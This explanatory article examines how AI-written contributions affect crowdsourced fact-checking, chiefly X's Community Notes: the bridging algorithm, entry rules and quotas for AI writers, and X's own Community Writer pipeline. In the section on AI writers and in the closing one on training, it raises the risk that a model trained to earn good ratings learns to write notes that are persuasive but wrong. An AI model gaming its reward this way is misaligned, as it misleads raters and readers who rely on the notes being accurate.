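# What happens to crowdsourced verification when AI writes many of the contributions

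## How crowds check claims, and why independence matters

In crowdsourced verification, large numbers of volunteers, rather than an editor or a professional fact-checker, check factual claims. Some volunteers propose information, others judge it, and a rule turns the judgments into a decision about what readers see. Community Notes on the social network X, Wikipedia, and question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another, all work this way. Their designers assumed that people would write the proposals, but language models now write many of them. How far readers can still trust the crowd's verdict depends on how each system turns proposals into verdicts.

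### Writing and judging

A post on X claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. As the Columbia Journalism Review recounts, someone proposed a note refuting the claim the same day, and about three hours later it had enough support from other users for X to display it under the post. The person behind a Telegram channel then urged its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note as not helpful. After about a day, X stopped displaying the note.

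Suppose a reader notices that the Wikipedia article on her town gives an old population figure. She enters the new one and cites the latest census, and the change goes live at once. Another volunteer, who watches the article, checks the census page, finds the same number and leaves the edit alone. If the numbers had differed, he would have undone the edit with one click. On Stack Overflow, a beginner might ask why JavaScript sorts the number 10 before 9. Someone answers that the default sort compares numbers as text, and gives a line of code that fixes the problem. Readers who try the code and find that it works vote the answer up.

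In each case, someone writes a contribution (the note, the edit, the answer) and other people, the raters, judge it. AI can be used for either job. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) divide the writing of a note into choosing a post, researching it, weighing the evidence and drafting the text. The researchers, who include members of X's Community Notes team, argue that a language model could do all of this as long as only people rate the result, because trust in a note depends almost entirely on who evaluated it rather than who drafted it. X has divided the work this way since July 2025, when it began accepting notes from AI writers, which are accounts run by language-model software. In practice, the division is less clear, because a rater can consult a chatbot before voting, and Li and colleagues themselves suggest AI tools for raters,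 such as a pair of models that generate arguments for and against a note.

The systems also differ in what happens when nobody reviews a contribution. An unrated note stays hidden, but an unchecked Wikipedia edit stays up, and an answer without votes remains visible for readers to assess themselves. If contributions arrive faster than people can review them, some good notes will therefore stay hidden on Community Notes and some bad text will remain on Wikipedia.

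### The bridging algorithm

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. It first used a supermajority vote, in which a note qualified if at least 84 percent of its ratings were "helpful" (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022, *Birdwatch*). Such a vote favors whichever side has more raters. Contributors tended to approve of notes by people who shared their politics, according to research reviewed in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026). Twitter replaced the vote with a bridging algorithm, which scores a note higher when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since launched or tested similar systems.

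A rater marks a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 or 0. The core of the algorithm does not use the text of the note or any information about the raters' politics. It works from a very large and mostly empty table of who gave which rating to which note, and it fits a model to that table:

**predicted rating = general mean + rater term + note term + (rater factor × note factor)**

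In the technical papers, this is written as r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ. The general mean, μ, reflects how favorable ratings are overall. The rater term, iᵤ, captures generosity, since some people mark nearly everything as helpful. The rater factor, fᵤ, and the note factor, fₙ, place the rater and the note on the same spectrum of viewpoints. The model predicts a better rating when the two factors have the same sign, because their product is positive, and a worse one when the signs differ. The note term, iₙ, determines whether the note is published, and it measures the helpfulness that generosity and viewpoint don't explain.

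The algorithm finds all these values at once by minimizing the squared error between predicted and real ratings, plus a penalty for every value that differs from zero. The penalty weight is 0.15 for the general mean, the rater terms and the note terms, but only 0.03 for the factors. Explaining a rating by viewpoint therefore adds a smaller penalty than explaining it by the quality of the note.

When only like-minded people have rated a note, all of them favorably, the model can attribute their approval to the note itself or to the match in viewpoint. For raters with a factor of 1, the split with the smallest total penalty assigns five-sixths of the approval to viewpoint and one-sixth to the note term. The viewpoint explanation fails only when people at the other end of the spectrum also approve, because a note factor that raises predictions at one end lowers them at the other. The note term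 then has to rise. Wojcik and colleagues penalized the note term more heavily because they preferred to miss good notes rather than show bad ones.

An example with four raters and two notes shows the effect. Ana, Ben and Chloe usually agree with each other, and Dev usually disagrees with them.

| Rater | Rater factor | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chloe | +1 | 1 | 0 |
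| Dev | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Both notes have three helpful ratings out of four, so a vote count cannot distinguish them. We assume a general mean of 0.17, the value that *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports for X's full data. We also set the rater terms to zero and leave out the penalties for now.

On Note A, the three allies each rated 0.83 above the mean and Dev rated 0.17 below it. The note term plus the note factor must equal 0.83, and the note term minus the note factor must equal −0.17, so the note term is 0.33 and the note factor is 0.50. On Note B, the allies' average rating is 0.67, or 0.50 above the mean, and Dev's is 0.83 above it. The note term is halfway between, at 0.66, and the note factor is −0.17. Only Note B's note term clears the 0.40 bar for publication, because Dev's approval raises it more than a third approval from allies who already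 agree with each other would.

When the penalty on the note term is restored, a note with few ratings stays close to zero however favorable they are, because the penalty's weight is fixed while the ratings' combined weight grows with their number. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that under X's current settings each note in effect starts with about nine "ghost" ratings of zero, so a note with *k* real ratings keeps only *k*/(*k* + 9) of its average. Note B, with four ratings, drops from 0.66 to about 0.20 and stays hidden. If later raters keep up the same average, it crosses the bar at the fourteenth rating. Note A never crosses the bar because its average is already below it.

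The strength of this pull is somewhat uncertain. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings. They summed the squared errors instead of averaging them, as they say X's published code does. Calculated this way, the penalty amounts to about 0.15 of a rating and would hardly matter after the first few votes. The two papers find an effect in the same direction but differ enormously on its size.

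### Three statuses, and what they cost

A note gets helpful status, which X calls "Currently Rated Helpful" (CRH), if its note term is at least 0.40 and it passes some further checks. X then shows it to everyone. One of the checks requires a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and Note A would fail that too. A note with a term of −0.08 or lower gets not-helpful status, "Currently Rated Not Helpful" (CRNH). Anything in between is "Needs More Ratings" (NMR), meaning there is no verdict. The status can change as ratings arrive, until it locks two weeks after the note's creation. The Kennedy note went from helpful status back to Needs More Ratings.

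Notes get that middle status for different reasons. Some divide their raters, some have hardly any raters, and others are popular on all sides but short of votes. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that had passed every gate except the 0.40 bar and found that a third of them had a high enough average and needed only more ratings. Among the older notes in that third, 44 percent received no further rating from a qualified rater after their first day, so waiting often doesn't help. Overall, only about 9 percent of notes reach helpful status, on average 26 hours after the post went up, when most of its readers have already seen it.

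The drawback of requiring agreement is easiest to see in politics. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that X had left 93.1 percent of the false claims it examined about the 2026 US midterm elections without a visible note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). That figure does not separate posts on which nobody proposed a note from posts whose notes failed to win agreement, so the algorithm explains only some of the missing notes.

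The bridging algorithm is cautious, but it does seem to pick better notes than a vote. Wojcik and colleagues, all of them Twitter staff, tested this in survey experiments in which some Twitter users saw a misleading tweet alone and others saw it with a note. In December 2021, notes chosen by supermajority vote made people 22 percent less likely to agree with the tweet, no better than the average of all the notes tested. Notes chosen by the algorithm made them 41 percent less likely. Republicans found the algorithm's choices more helpful by about ten percentage points, and Democrats by about three. However, the researchers had also used this survey to choose among candidate algorithms, which biases the winner's result upward. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was about 26 percent, for notes selected using a lower score threshold than publication required.

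A single spectrum of viewpoints also captures disagreement only crudely. When Andreou and Sirivianos gave the model two dimensions, the first matched left and right in politics and the second appeared to reflect trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5 percent of those that were neutral on the second dimension and 11.7 percent of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse. But people in the same party can still disagree deeply about whom to believe, and a one-dimensional algorithm can't detect when a note wins agreement across that divide.

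### Sources on Wikipedia, votes on answers

Wikipedia checks claims without using a score. Anyone can edit most articles, and anyone else can revert the edit in seconds because the site keeps every earlier version. Editors who keep undoing each other's work are supposed to stop and settle the matter on the article's discussion page. They argue there mostly about sources, because under Wikipedia's verifiability rule a reader must be able to check a statement against a published reliable source. A retired engineer who knows from experience how a bridge was built cannot add that to the article on his own authority, even if he is right. If someone challenges a statement, the editor who wants to keep it has to produce the source.

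When a claim cites a source, people can check it without knowing the subject. A volunteer checking a town's census figure needs no knowledge of the town and only has to open the cited page and compare two numbers. This method is reliable when people do the checking, but its failures are hard to see because an edit that ten people have checked looks the same as one that nobody has read. A footnote to a real publication can also make a sentence seem credible when the publication does not support it.

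Question-and-answer sites work more like elections. On Stack Overflow, an answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Every vote counts equally, and no algorithm adjusts for voters' viewpoints. This is often good enough for programming, because voters can run the code. But many questions can't be tested this way, and each new voter can see the current score. An answer with a few early upvotes may attract more simply because those votes make it look good.

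### Why errors have to be partly independent

The classic argument for trusting a crowd comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question that has one right answer. Each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, meaning that one person's error does not make another person's error more likely. Then the majority is right more often than any single member of equal skill, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right about 65 percent of the time, a majority of eleven about 75 percent, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. Correct judgments pile up on the same answer while independent mistakes fall now on one member and now on another, so they rarely add up to a majority.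 (If members are wrong more often than right, the same arithmetic makes a large group worse than a small one.)

If ten of the eleven raters copy the first, the vote is always unanimous but still right only 60 percent of the time. Real crowds fall between full independence and full copying, and statisticians can express a partly correlated group as an equivalent, smaller number of independent raters. Some correlation is harmless, since honest raters who read the same good source will agree, but shared mistakes make the vote less reliable.

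Platforms try to keep ratings independent. In a request for advice to its Oversight Board, Meta (2025) explains that it hides the names of note authors so that neither the author's identity nor other people's votes sway a rating. The original Birdwatch design ignored raters who had matched the provisional outcome on fewer than 66 percent of the notes that counted. To stop raters from building a good record by copying others, it calculated this percentage using only the first five ratings on a note, and only those from the note's first 48 hours, before a verdict or any rating data became public.

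But the same record-keeping also gives raters who want to advance a reason to guess what others will say. Under the current rules, as Mohammadi and colleagues describe them, a contributor's standing rises when a rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it does not, and newcomers must earn a score of five this way before they can write notes. According to Andreou and Sirivianos's summary, *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) argues that such rules push raters in the minority toward the majority's view, and proposes weighting people by their demonstrated reliability instead.

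Dependence can also arise among the writers, with different consequences. If one language model drafts notes on a hundred posts and relies on the same mistaken news article for all of them, the notes will all be wrong, and raters will have no differently sourced note to prefer. Raters can still open the article, see the mistake and reject all the notes. Uniform writing gives raters less to choose from but doesn't impair their judgment, as long as they check sources and don't simply reward a confident tone that all the notes share.

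If the raters depend on one another, no later stage can catch the error. Suppose a hundred different people write the notes from different sources, but the raters all check them with the same chatbot. The bridging algorithm gives little protection here. It discounts agreement among people with similar viewpoints, but when Ana and Dev take the same mistake from the chatbot, it treats this as agreement between people with opposing viewpoints. If the chatbot leads all four raters in the example to mark a false note as helpful, the note factor is zero and the note term, before the pull toward zero, is 0.83, well above the 0.66 that Note B got from raters who judged independently.

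## X opens Community Notes to AI writers

Li and colleagues argued for AI writers in June 2025, before Community Notes accepted notes from any software. They wanted people to keep writing too, and expected each kind of writer to cover what the other missed. A model can quickly summarize widely available information and address obscure claims that no volunteer gets to. People do better with breaking news, subjects that take specialist knowledge, and posts where the writer has to guess how readers will understand them. The researchers also warned that volunteers might lose interest once machines did much of the writing, that raters might have too little time for all the new notes, and that a model trained to earn good ratings might learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong.

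### From announcement to collaborative notes

In July 2025, X announced its AI Note Writer API, an interface that developers' programs could use to fetch posts and submit notes. According to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*, X promised that anyone could sign up and use any technology, and that it would score AI notes with the same algorithm as human ones. AI writers would have to earn the ability to write notes, and X would label their notes and show them only on posts where users had requested one.

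X admitted the first AI writer on September 2, 2025, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by members of the Community Notes team. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that an AI writer had become the program's most prolific contributor by mid-November. The writer, Zesty Walnut Grackle (X gives every contributor a random pseudonym), had submitted 1,143 notes since the start of September, more than twice as many as anyone else. Its subjects were as varied as who coined the word "podcast" and why a flag was lying on the ground near the White House. Of its notes, 174 had helpful status, compared with 105 for the most successful human writer.

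In February 2026, X began testing collaborative notes. When a contributor requests a note on a post, X's chatbot Grok drafts one, and other contributors rate the draft or suggest changes. The system reviews these suggestions and decides whether a new version is a meaningful improvement (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026). At first, only people with "top writer" status could start a collaborative note. That status requires a lifetime hit rate of at least 4 percent and at least ten more helpful notes than not-helpful ones, and 3.5 percent of the people writing notes in June 2026 had it. Collaborative notes weaken the separation Li and colleagues drew between writing and judging, because the people who suggest changes come from the same pool as the people who rate the result.

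### How an AI writer gets in

To enroll an AI writer, a developer needs an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and doesn't already contribute to Community Notes. The software then submits test notes, which don't receive ratings, and X applies three automatic checks to the latest 50. One requires that the links in at least 95 percent of the notes lead to pages that load. Another uses a classifier, which must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98 percent of the notes.

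The last check uses a small language model called ClaimOpinion, which X trained on past ratings to predict whether raters will find that a note addresses the post's claim and keeps opinion out. At least 30 percent of the test notes must score higher than the weakest fifth of notes that reached helpful status, and no more than 30 percent may score as low as the weakest twentieth. In a random batch of helpful notes, about 80 percent would score above the first threshold and 5 percent would fall below the second, so an AI writer can qualify with much weaker notes than those X usually shows.

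None of the checks compares a note with its source. A polite, relevant note could pass even if it linked to a page that contradicts it, and only the raters could notice.

Some developers add stricter tests of their own. *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, by the journalist Mahadevan, describes a bot that covers only US politics. One model discards posts on other subjects, the software searches for fact-checks and official records, and a stronger model drafts a note if the evidence directly addresses the claim. An earlier version invented web addresses, so the software now rejects any note in which the model wrote a link itself, and it cites only pages that a search returned. The bot rejects most posts, and it was still submitting test notes when Mahadevan described it.

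Miller and colleagues counted 65 accounts that had started the entry process, and 32 of them went on to publish notes. Of the other 33, only five failed a quality check, all on ClaimOpinion. Thirteen never submitted the 50 required notes, and 15 passed every check but never published a note. The entry rules have directly excluded few AI writers, although they may have discouraged some developers from finishing.

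### Quotas and feeds

Once an AI writer is in, its hit rate determines how many notes it may submit each day:

**hit rate = (helpful notes − not-helpful notes) ÷ all notes counted**

X calculates this over the writer's last 100 notes and again over the last 14 days, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day figure leaves out notes that have no verdict and fewer than ten ratings, so writers aren't penalized for covering posts that few people see.

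| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

The quota rises linearly between these points, by 30 notes a day for each percentage point from 10 to 15 percent and by 60 for each point from 15 to 20 percent. A writer that doubles its hit rate from 10 to 20 percent can therefore submit ten times as many notes.

Zesty Walnut Grackle's record shows how this works, although Mantzarlis does not give its number of not-helpful notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a think tank, found that 2.3 percent of AI notes received not-helpful status between September 2025 and March 2026. At that rate, Zesty would have had about 26. Its hit rate would be (174 − 26) ÷ 1,143, or 12.95 percent, and its quota 50 + 30 × 2.95, or 138 notes a day after rounding down. But X also limits a writer to five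 times its average daily output over the last 30 days. Zesty had averaged about 14 notes a day since September, so at that pace its actual limit would be around 70. This calculation applies the rules X published in 2026 to the bot's whole record, so the true limit in November 2025 may have been different. Zesty probably still had room to write more, since it published only 25 notes on one busy day.

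The quota also falls quickly after "not helpful" verdicts. New writers may submit ten notes a day, but a writer is limited to five if three of its last five verdicts are "not helpful", and to two if eight of its last ten are. Human writers face no such formula. Among their notes that have a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4 percent are helpful and 9.0 percent are not helpful. The difference, a hit rate of 1.4 percent, would give an AI writer the minimum quota of five notes a day.

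These rules protect raters from a flood of bad notes, but they also reward developers for choosing subjects people readily agree on. Mahadevan expects the political bot to have a low success rate because of its subject. X's formula would then allow it fewer notes than a bot that sticks to doctored photos and celebrity rumors.

A good record also gives an AI writer more posts to choose from. X sorts candidate posts into four feeds according to how strongly users have signaled that a post needs a note. These were the feeds in June 2026:

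| Feed | Posts per day | Signal from users | Median age of posts | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | Several note requests, strongest demand | 10 hours | Every AI writer |
| Large | 2,308 | Several note requests | 10 hours | Writers with 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5%, and at most 10% not-helpful notes |
| XL | 6,489 | One note request | 9 hours | As for Large |
| XXL | 24,389 | One indirect signal, such as asking Grok whether the post is true | 3 hours | As for Large, plus at least 100 more helpful than not-helpful notes in 90 days |

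The XXL feed goes beyond what X announced in July 2025 by including posts for which nobody has requested a note. It also gives its writers a head start, because the fastest tenth of its posts arrive within nine minutes of publication, compared with about two hours in the Small feed. Writers that qualify for XXL can also see the ratings on their own notes in real time. Most outside developers don't work at this scale. AI writers other than X's own wrote 95 percent of their notes on posts from the Small and Large feeds.

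Every AI writer, whatever its record, can submit notes through the API only on posts it classifies as misleading, as Purnell points out. People can also write notes supporting posts they consider accurate, and about 18 percent of human notes do this.

### How quickly AI notes spread

Purnell counted the notes that AI writers and people submitted each month:

| Month | AI notes | Human notes | AI share |
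|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 93 | 59,880 | 0.2% |
| October 2025 | 1,656 | 62,373 | 2.6% |
| November 2025 | 2,376 | 62,378 | 3.7% |
| December 2025 | 3,688 | 61,996 | 5.6% |
| January 2026 | 7,641 | 69,669 | 9.9% |
| February 2026 | 8,109 | 69,401 | 10.5% |
| March 2026 (to the 23rd) | 7,901 | 54,433 | 12.7% |

AI's share of visible notes grew faster because AI notes reached helpful status more often. In the first months, eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 percent of each day's visible notes, according to a Tow Center analysis reported in the Columbia Journalism Review. The share averaged 11 percent in December and about 18 percent in early January, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. It was about 23 percent in mid-February, when Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) predicted in *Briefing* that AI notes would make up half of visible notes by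 December.

On May 5, AI notes peaked at 58.8 percent of helpful Community Notes on X, according to Indicator's tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, which counts collaborative notes as AI notes. Indicator also found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

The volunteers had never shared the writing evenly either. In 2024, the most productive 7.5 percent of authors wrote half of the helpful notes, according to research that Indicator described. But between 30,000 and 40,000 people wrote at least one note in a typical month that year, so that 7.5 percent was more than 2,000 people.

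### Who runs the accounts

For most of the first year, it was hard to tell who ran the AI writers. Purnell noted in June 2026 that X had published neither the operators' names nor the models they used. A few operators had identified themselves. In *World's First AI Community Note*, the developer Nathan Young, who blogs as nathanpmyoung, described building an early AI writer and hoped to raise money for an organization to continue the work. Academic researchers ran other AI writers. In May, Indicator wrote that power over the notes was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told Indicator that people "clearly value notes from AI writers".

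In September, Miller and colleagues, including Coleman, revealed that X itself ran the largest AI writer, the Community Writer, through several accounts. In June, the Community Writer produced 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those with helpful status. DiResta (2026) updated these figures in *Briefing* using X's data. In September, six accounts running on the Community Writer submitted more than 90 percent of all AI notes and wrote 55 percent of all helpful notes, human and AI combined. Many of the notes that Indicator had credited to hobbyists in May were therefore probably X's own.

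X says its Community Writer gets no special treatment. It runs separately from the company's internal systems, uses the same public API as everyone else, and has to meet the same entry requirements and quotas. DiResta argues that it still has advantages that outsiders can't match. Notes often cite other posts on X, which the company's engineers can search for free, while outside developers have to pay for access to these posts or for Grok. The Community Writer also drafted about 240,000 notes in June, of which roughly 3,600 were rated helpful, and few volunteers could afford to produce so many unsuccessful drafts.

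In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), DiResta describes her own bot, which drafts notes about US elections for her to approve. She reports that state and local government websites often block automated access. Election officials sometimes explain an incident on X or Facebook, where a person can read the explanation but her bot often can't. The bot then has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere. X's account of fairness is compatible with DiResta's, since X describes the rules and she describes what it takes to compete under them. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of AI writers does not control for operating costs.

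The quota also limits each account rather than the company or person behind it, so an operator with several accounts can submit far more than the limit for one. A single account can submit at most 500 notes a day. According to X's own figures, the Community Writer submitted notes about 40,000 times over 28 days in June, or more than 1,400 times a day. X says it uses several accounts so that it can test experimental features and models without disturbing the main system.

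Raters still decide which notes appear, so X can't publish a note on its own, but it strongly influences what they judge. X's software now selects the posts and sources for more than half of the notes that readers see, and a mistake it makes repeatedly can appear in notes from all six accounts. Li and colleagues had hoped that many different writers would compete.

### Addition or replacement

Whether AI notes add to human work or replace it depends partly on which notes one counts. Purnell counted submissions and found that people wrote somewhat more notes in February 2026 than in September 2025. He concluded that AI writers were adding capacity and did not appear to be displacing human writers. But his data end in March, when AI wrote only about an eighth of all notes, so they can't show whether displacement began later.

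Human participation was declining before AI writers arrived. Community Notes received 26 percent fewer notes in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024, and the number of people writing at least one note a month fell by 8.4 percent, according to Indicator (2025). New writers also became less likely to continue. Of those who wrote their first note in January 2024, 67 percent wrote another within four months, compared with 54 percent of those who started in February 2025. AI writers can't have caused these declines, because X admitted the first one in September 2025 and they wrote very little that autumn. Purnell's stable numbers therefore start from a low point.

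According to X's own figures, reported by Miller and colleagues, the number of notes reaching helpful status and becoming visible each day grew by 86 percent between the four weeks before September 1, 2025, when there were no AI notes, and the four weeks before September 20, 2026. For every 100 helpful notes a day at the start, there were 186 a year later. The Community Writer's share was 52 percent in June. If its share was the same in September, everyone else wrote about 89 of the 186.

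The growth figure runs to September, but the share comes from June. DiResta's figure of 55 percent for September fits better, although it covers the calendar month and X's four weeks began in late August. It leaves about 84 notes a day for everyone else, including other AI writers. People therefore wrote at least 16 percent fewer helpful notes than a year earlier, although readers see many more notes overall.

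This decline is compatible with Purnell's findings if people still submit notes but fewer of those notes succeed. X's June figures suggest that this is happening. If the Community Writer's 40,000 or so submissions were 41 percent of the total, everyone else submitted between 2,000 and 2,300 notes a day. This is a range because X counts posts in one figure and notes in the other. Purnell's data imply that people submitted about 2,000 notes a day in September 2025 and 2,500 in February 2026. By June, people were probably writing fewer notes than in February, but not many fewer than before AI writers arrived.

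The reason fewer human notes succeed is harder to establish. Miller and colleagues argue that AI mostly extends coverage. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 42 percent had no proposed note from a person and 30 percent had none from AI. But they also suggest that on most posts where only AI wrote, human contributors saw its note, found it helpful and decided not to propose another. AI replaced any of them who would otherwise have written one, even if they were willing. The 42 percent therefore includes both posts that people would never have covered and posts that they would have covered if AI hadn't done so first. When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer's was the earliest 60 percent of the time, excluding notes it later deleted. To separate the two groups of posts, X would have to withhold AI notes from a random selection of posts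 and see how many people wrote notes on them.

So far there is less sign of the overload that Li and colleagues feared. The Community Writer wrote 41 percent of notes in June, but its notes received only 22 percent of ratings, partly because it withdraws notes that are doing badly. DiResta reports that 88 percent of all notes remain at Needs More Ratings, a share that has been fairly stable for three years. Raters could not settle most notes even before AI writers joined, and the backlog has grown roughly in line with the number of notes.

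The effect on volunteers' motivation may take longer to appear. Zahra Arjmandi-Lari, Tom Stafford and a co-author, whose research Indicator described, compared people whose first note scored just above the 0.40 threshold for publication with people whose first note fell just short. The notes were presumably of similar quality, but X displayed only those above the threshold. Having a first note published made people about 5 percent more likely to write another. This small effect can explain only a little of the decline in participation, but it does mean that each beginner whose note loses out to an AI writer's is slightly less likely to try again.

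## How X's own AI note writer works

The Community Writer is a chain of models, most of which predict what raters will do. X has open-sourced it, including the prompts. Miller and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes for X, describe the version that ran from June 2 to June 29, 2026. X froze the code and models for those four weeks to measure a stable system.

### From post to note

Suppose an account with 80,000 followers posts a video of a collapsed bridge and says it fell this morning. The video is four years old and from another country. Nobody requests a note, but a reader asks Grok whether the post is true. That question alone puts the post in the XXL feed, where the Community Writer finds it.

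The post first goes through the Notable Post Model, a small neural network that estimates the chance that the post will end up with a helpful note from any writer. Its inputs include the post's likes, reposts and views, the author's followers and past notes, the language, the time of day and a numerical summary of the text. X trained it on earlier posts from the same feeds, labeled by whether they had received a helpful note. The model therefore predicts whether a note would succeed, not whether the post is false. A false post with 300 views will usually score badly, because a note needs about ten ratings to reach helpful status and so small an audience won't provide them. The bridge video is spreading quickly, so we can assume it passes.

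The post then joins one of several queues. The software processes the smallest feeds and the highest-scoring posts first. Within each queue it takes the newest post first, so during a backlog older posts wait while new ones are still processed quickly.

Two language models now research the video. Grok 4.20 is a general model with a long prompt that covers whether the post is misleading, whether the error matters enough for readers to value a note, and how to make the note concise, objective and convincing. CN Grok is a version of Grok that X trained further on Community Notes data. It has a short prompt and also receives links to other X posts that users suggested as sources when they requested a note. Both models can search the web and X, open pages, and look at images and video, and both can decline to write a note. Each produces up to three drafts. ClaimOpinion, the small model that X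 also uses in its entry test for AI writers, picks the best draft from each model.

The surviving drafts go to models that X calls rejectors. The Helpfulness Rejector, another specially trained Grok model, predicts whether raters will approve the note on that post. The software queries it five times per draft and applies a stricter standard when users have shown little demand for a note. The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the Community Writer's own last 100 helpful notes and last 100 failures to check whether the draft repeats a specific mistake. In June, the Community Writer earned helpful notes on about 130 posts a day, so its last 100 successes covered less than a day.

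The Screenshot Rejector handles posts with images or video. It compares stills from the bridge video with screenshots of the pages that the note cites. Because the note says the footage is old, a cited page must contain exactly the same footage, and an article about another bridge collapse would not be enough. If the model rejects the draft on the first query, the software runs the query three more times, and the model must accept the draft each time. These extra queries mostly help drafts that the model usually accepts but happened to reject the first time. If the answers were independent, a draft that the model accepts 90 percent of the time would pass 97 percent of the time, while the pass rate for one that it accepts 20 percent of the time would rise by less than a percentage point.

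If drafts from both models survive, the Community Writer submits the CN Grok draft. On a random 10 percent of posts, it may also submit the Grok 4.20 draft.

Raters can now see the note, and the software checks their ratings every 60 seconds. A Deletion Model estimates whether the note can still reach helpful status. It can withdraw the note after three or four ratings if it predicts failure with very high confidence, and it applies a lower threshold from the fifth rating on. The models draft a new version if the note has not reached helpful status after one hour, and again after three hours. A Revision Rejector accepts the new version only if it differs meaningfully from the original, for example by citing a better source or dropping an incorrect claim. For some posts that it first processed within 45 minutes of publication, the Community Writer waits another 45 minutes, during which users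 may suggest sources, and then scores the posts again.

### Where posts drop out

These are the results for the four weeks in June. A post can appear in several rows because posts move into smaller feeds as more users ask about them. The later columns leave out posts that already had a note from the Community Writer, except in the row for revisions.

| Feed or queue | Posts | Passed first filter | Drafted | Submitted | With a helpful note | Helpful, as share of submitted |
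|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11,995 | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 | 10.5% |
| Large | 64,627 | 55,840 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 | 7.9% |
| XL | 181,702 | 98,858 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 | 9.6% |
| XXL | 682,889 | 116,649 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 | 10.5% |
| Second attempts | 182,143 | 14,253 | 8,353 | 1,117 | 58 | 5.2% |
| Revisions | 37,388 | 36,632 | 35,993 | 1,363 | 78 | 5.7% |

In the XXL feed, the Notable Post Model discarded 566,240 posts, or 83 percent. The writing models produced a draft for about two-thirds of the rest, and the quality filters stopped 88 percent of those drafts. Raters found a note helpful on 946 of the 8,981 posts that remained, or one in every 722 posts that entered the feed.

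Raters have the final say on each submitted note, but the Community Writer's filters reject most drafts before raters see them. The filters are less strict where more users have asked for a note. In the XXL feed, 12 percent of posts with drafted notes led to a submission, compared with 28 percent in the Small feed, which skips the Notable Post Model. X tunes the thresholds separately for each feed, so submitted notes succeed at similar rates across feeds.

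Miller and colleagues checked how many posts with helpful human notes the first filter removed. The XXL feed contained 73.4 percent of all posts with such notes, and 55.8 percent remained after the filter. The model therefore dropped 24 percent of the posts in the feed that had helpful human notes, while dropping 83 percent of the feed overall. A post that passed was about four and a half times as likely to have a helpful human note as a random post from the feed.

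Some rejected posts come back after a user formally requests a note, which can put them in the XL feed. The filter there is looser, and 64.9 percent of the posts with helpful human notes passed it. For the posts that return this way, the first rejection only causes a delay. However, this measure counts only posts on which a person wrote a successful note. It leaves out posts that needed a note, failed the filter and never attracted a human writer, which is where an AI writer would have added most.

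### The June results

The Community Writer wrote 41 percent of proposed notes and received only 22 percent of ratings, but it produced 52 percent of helpful notes. These received 55 percent of all views of helpful notes. It earned almost four times as many helpful notes per rating as all other writers combined. Miller and colleagues also calculate that 29 percent of the ratings on its notes went to notes that became helpful, compared with 17 percent for top human writers.

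Speed explains some of the extra views. Excluding deleted notes, the Community Writer was first on 60 percent of the posts that another writer also covered. Compared only with other AI writers, it was first on 95 percent of shared posts, though DiResta puts that figure at 90 percent.

It is harder to say whether the Community Writer writes better notes than its competitors. Miller and colleagues compared success rates among notes that had reached a verdict, had at least ten ratings or had been deleted by their authors. The Community Writer had the highest rate, and its lead over all other AI writers combined was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.037). DiResta counted all its notes, including deleted ones, and found that about 9 percent reached helpful status, a rate similar to those of other leading AI writers and lower than those of some of the most prolific human writers. Both findings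 can be true if a few weak AI writers lower the competitors' average.

The Notable Post Model also raises the Community Writer's success rate by steering it toward posts on which notes tend to succeed. An equally good writer who chose posts at random would have a lower rate. X counted the results on June 30, when notes from the second half of the month were less than two weeks old and could still change status. The figures leave out collaborative notes.

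### Training on community feedback

In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed that AI writers learn from raters through a method they called reinforcement learning from community feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. AI companies commonly derive the reward from a small group of people who compare pairs of answers. Li and colleagues wanted to use the ratings of the whole Community Notes population. A separate model would predict how different types of raters would respond to a draft, and the software would use those predictions to calculate the draft's expected note term, which would serve as the reward.

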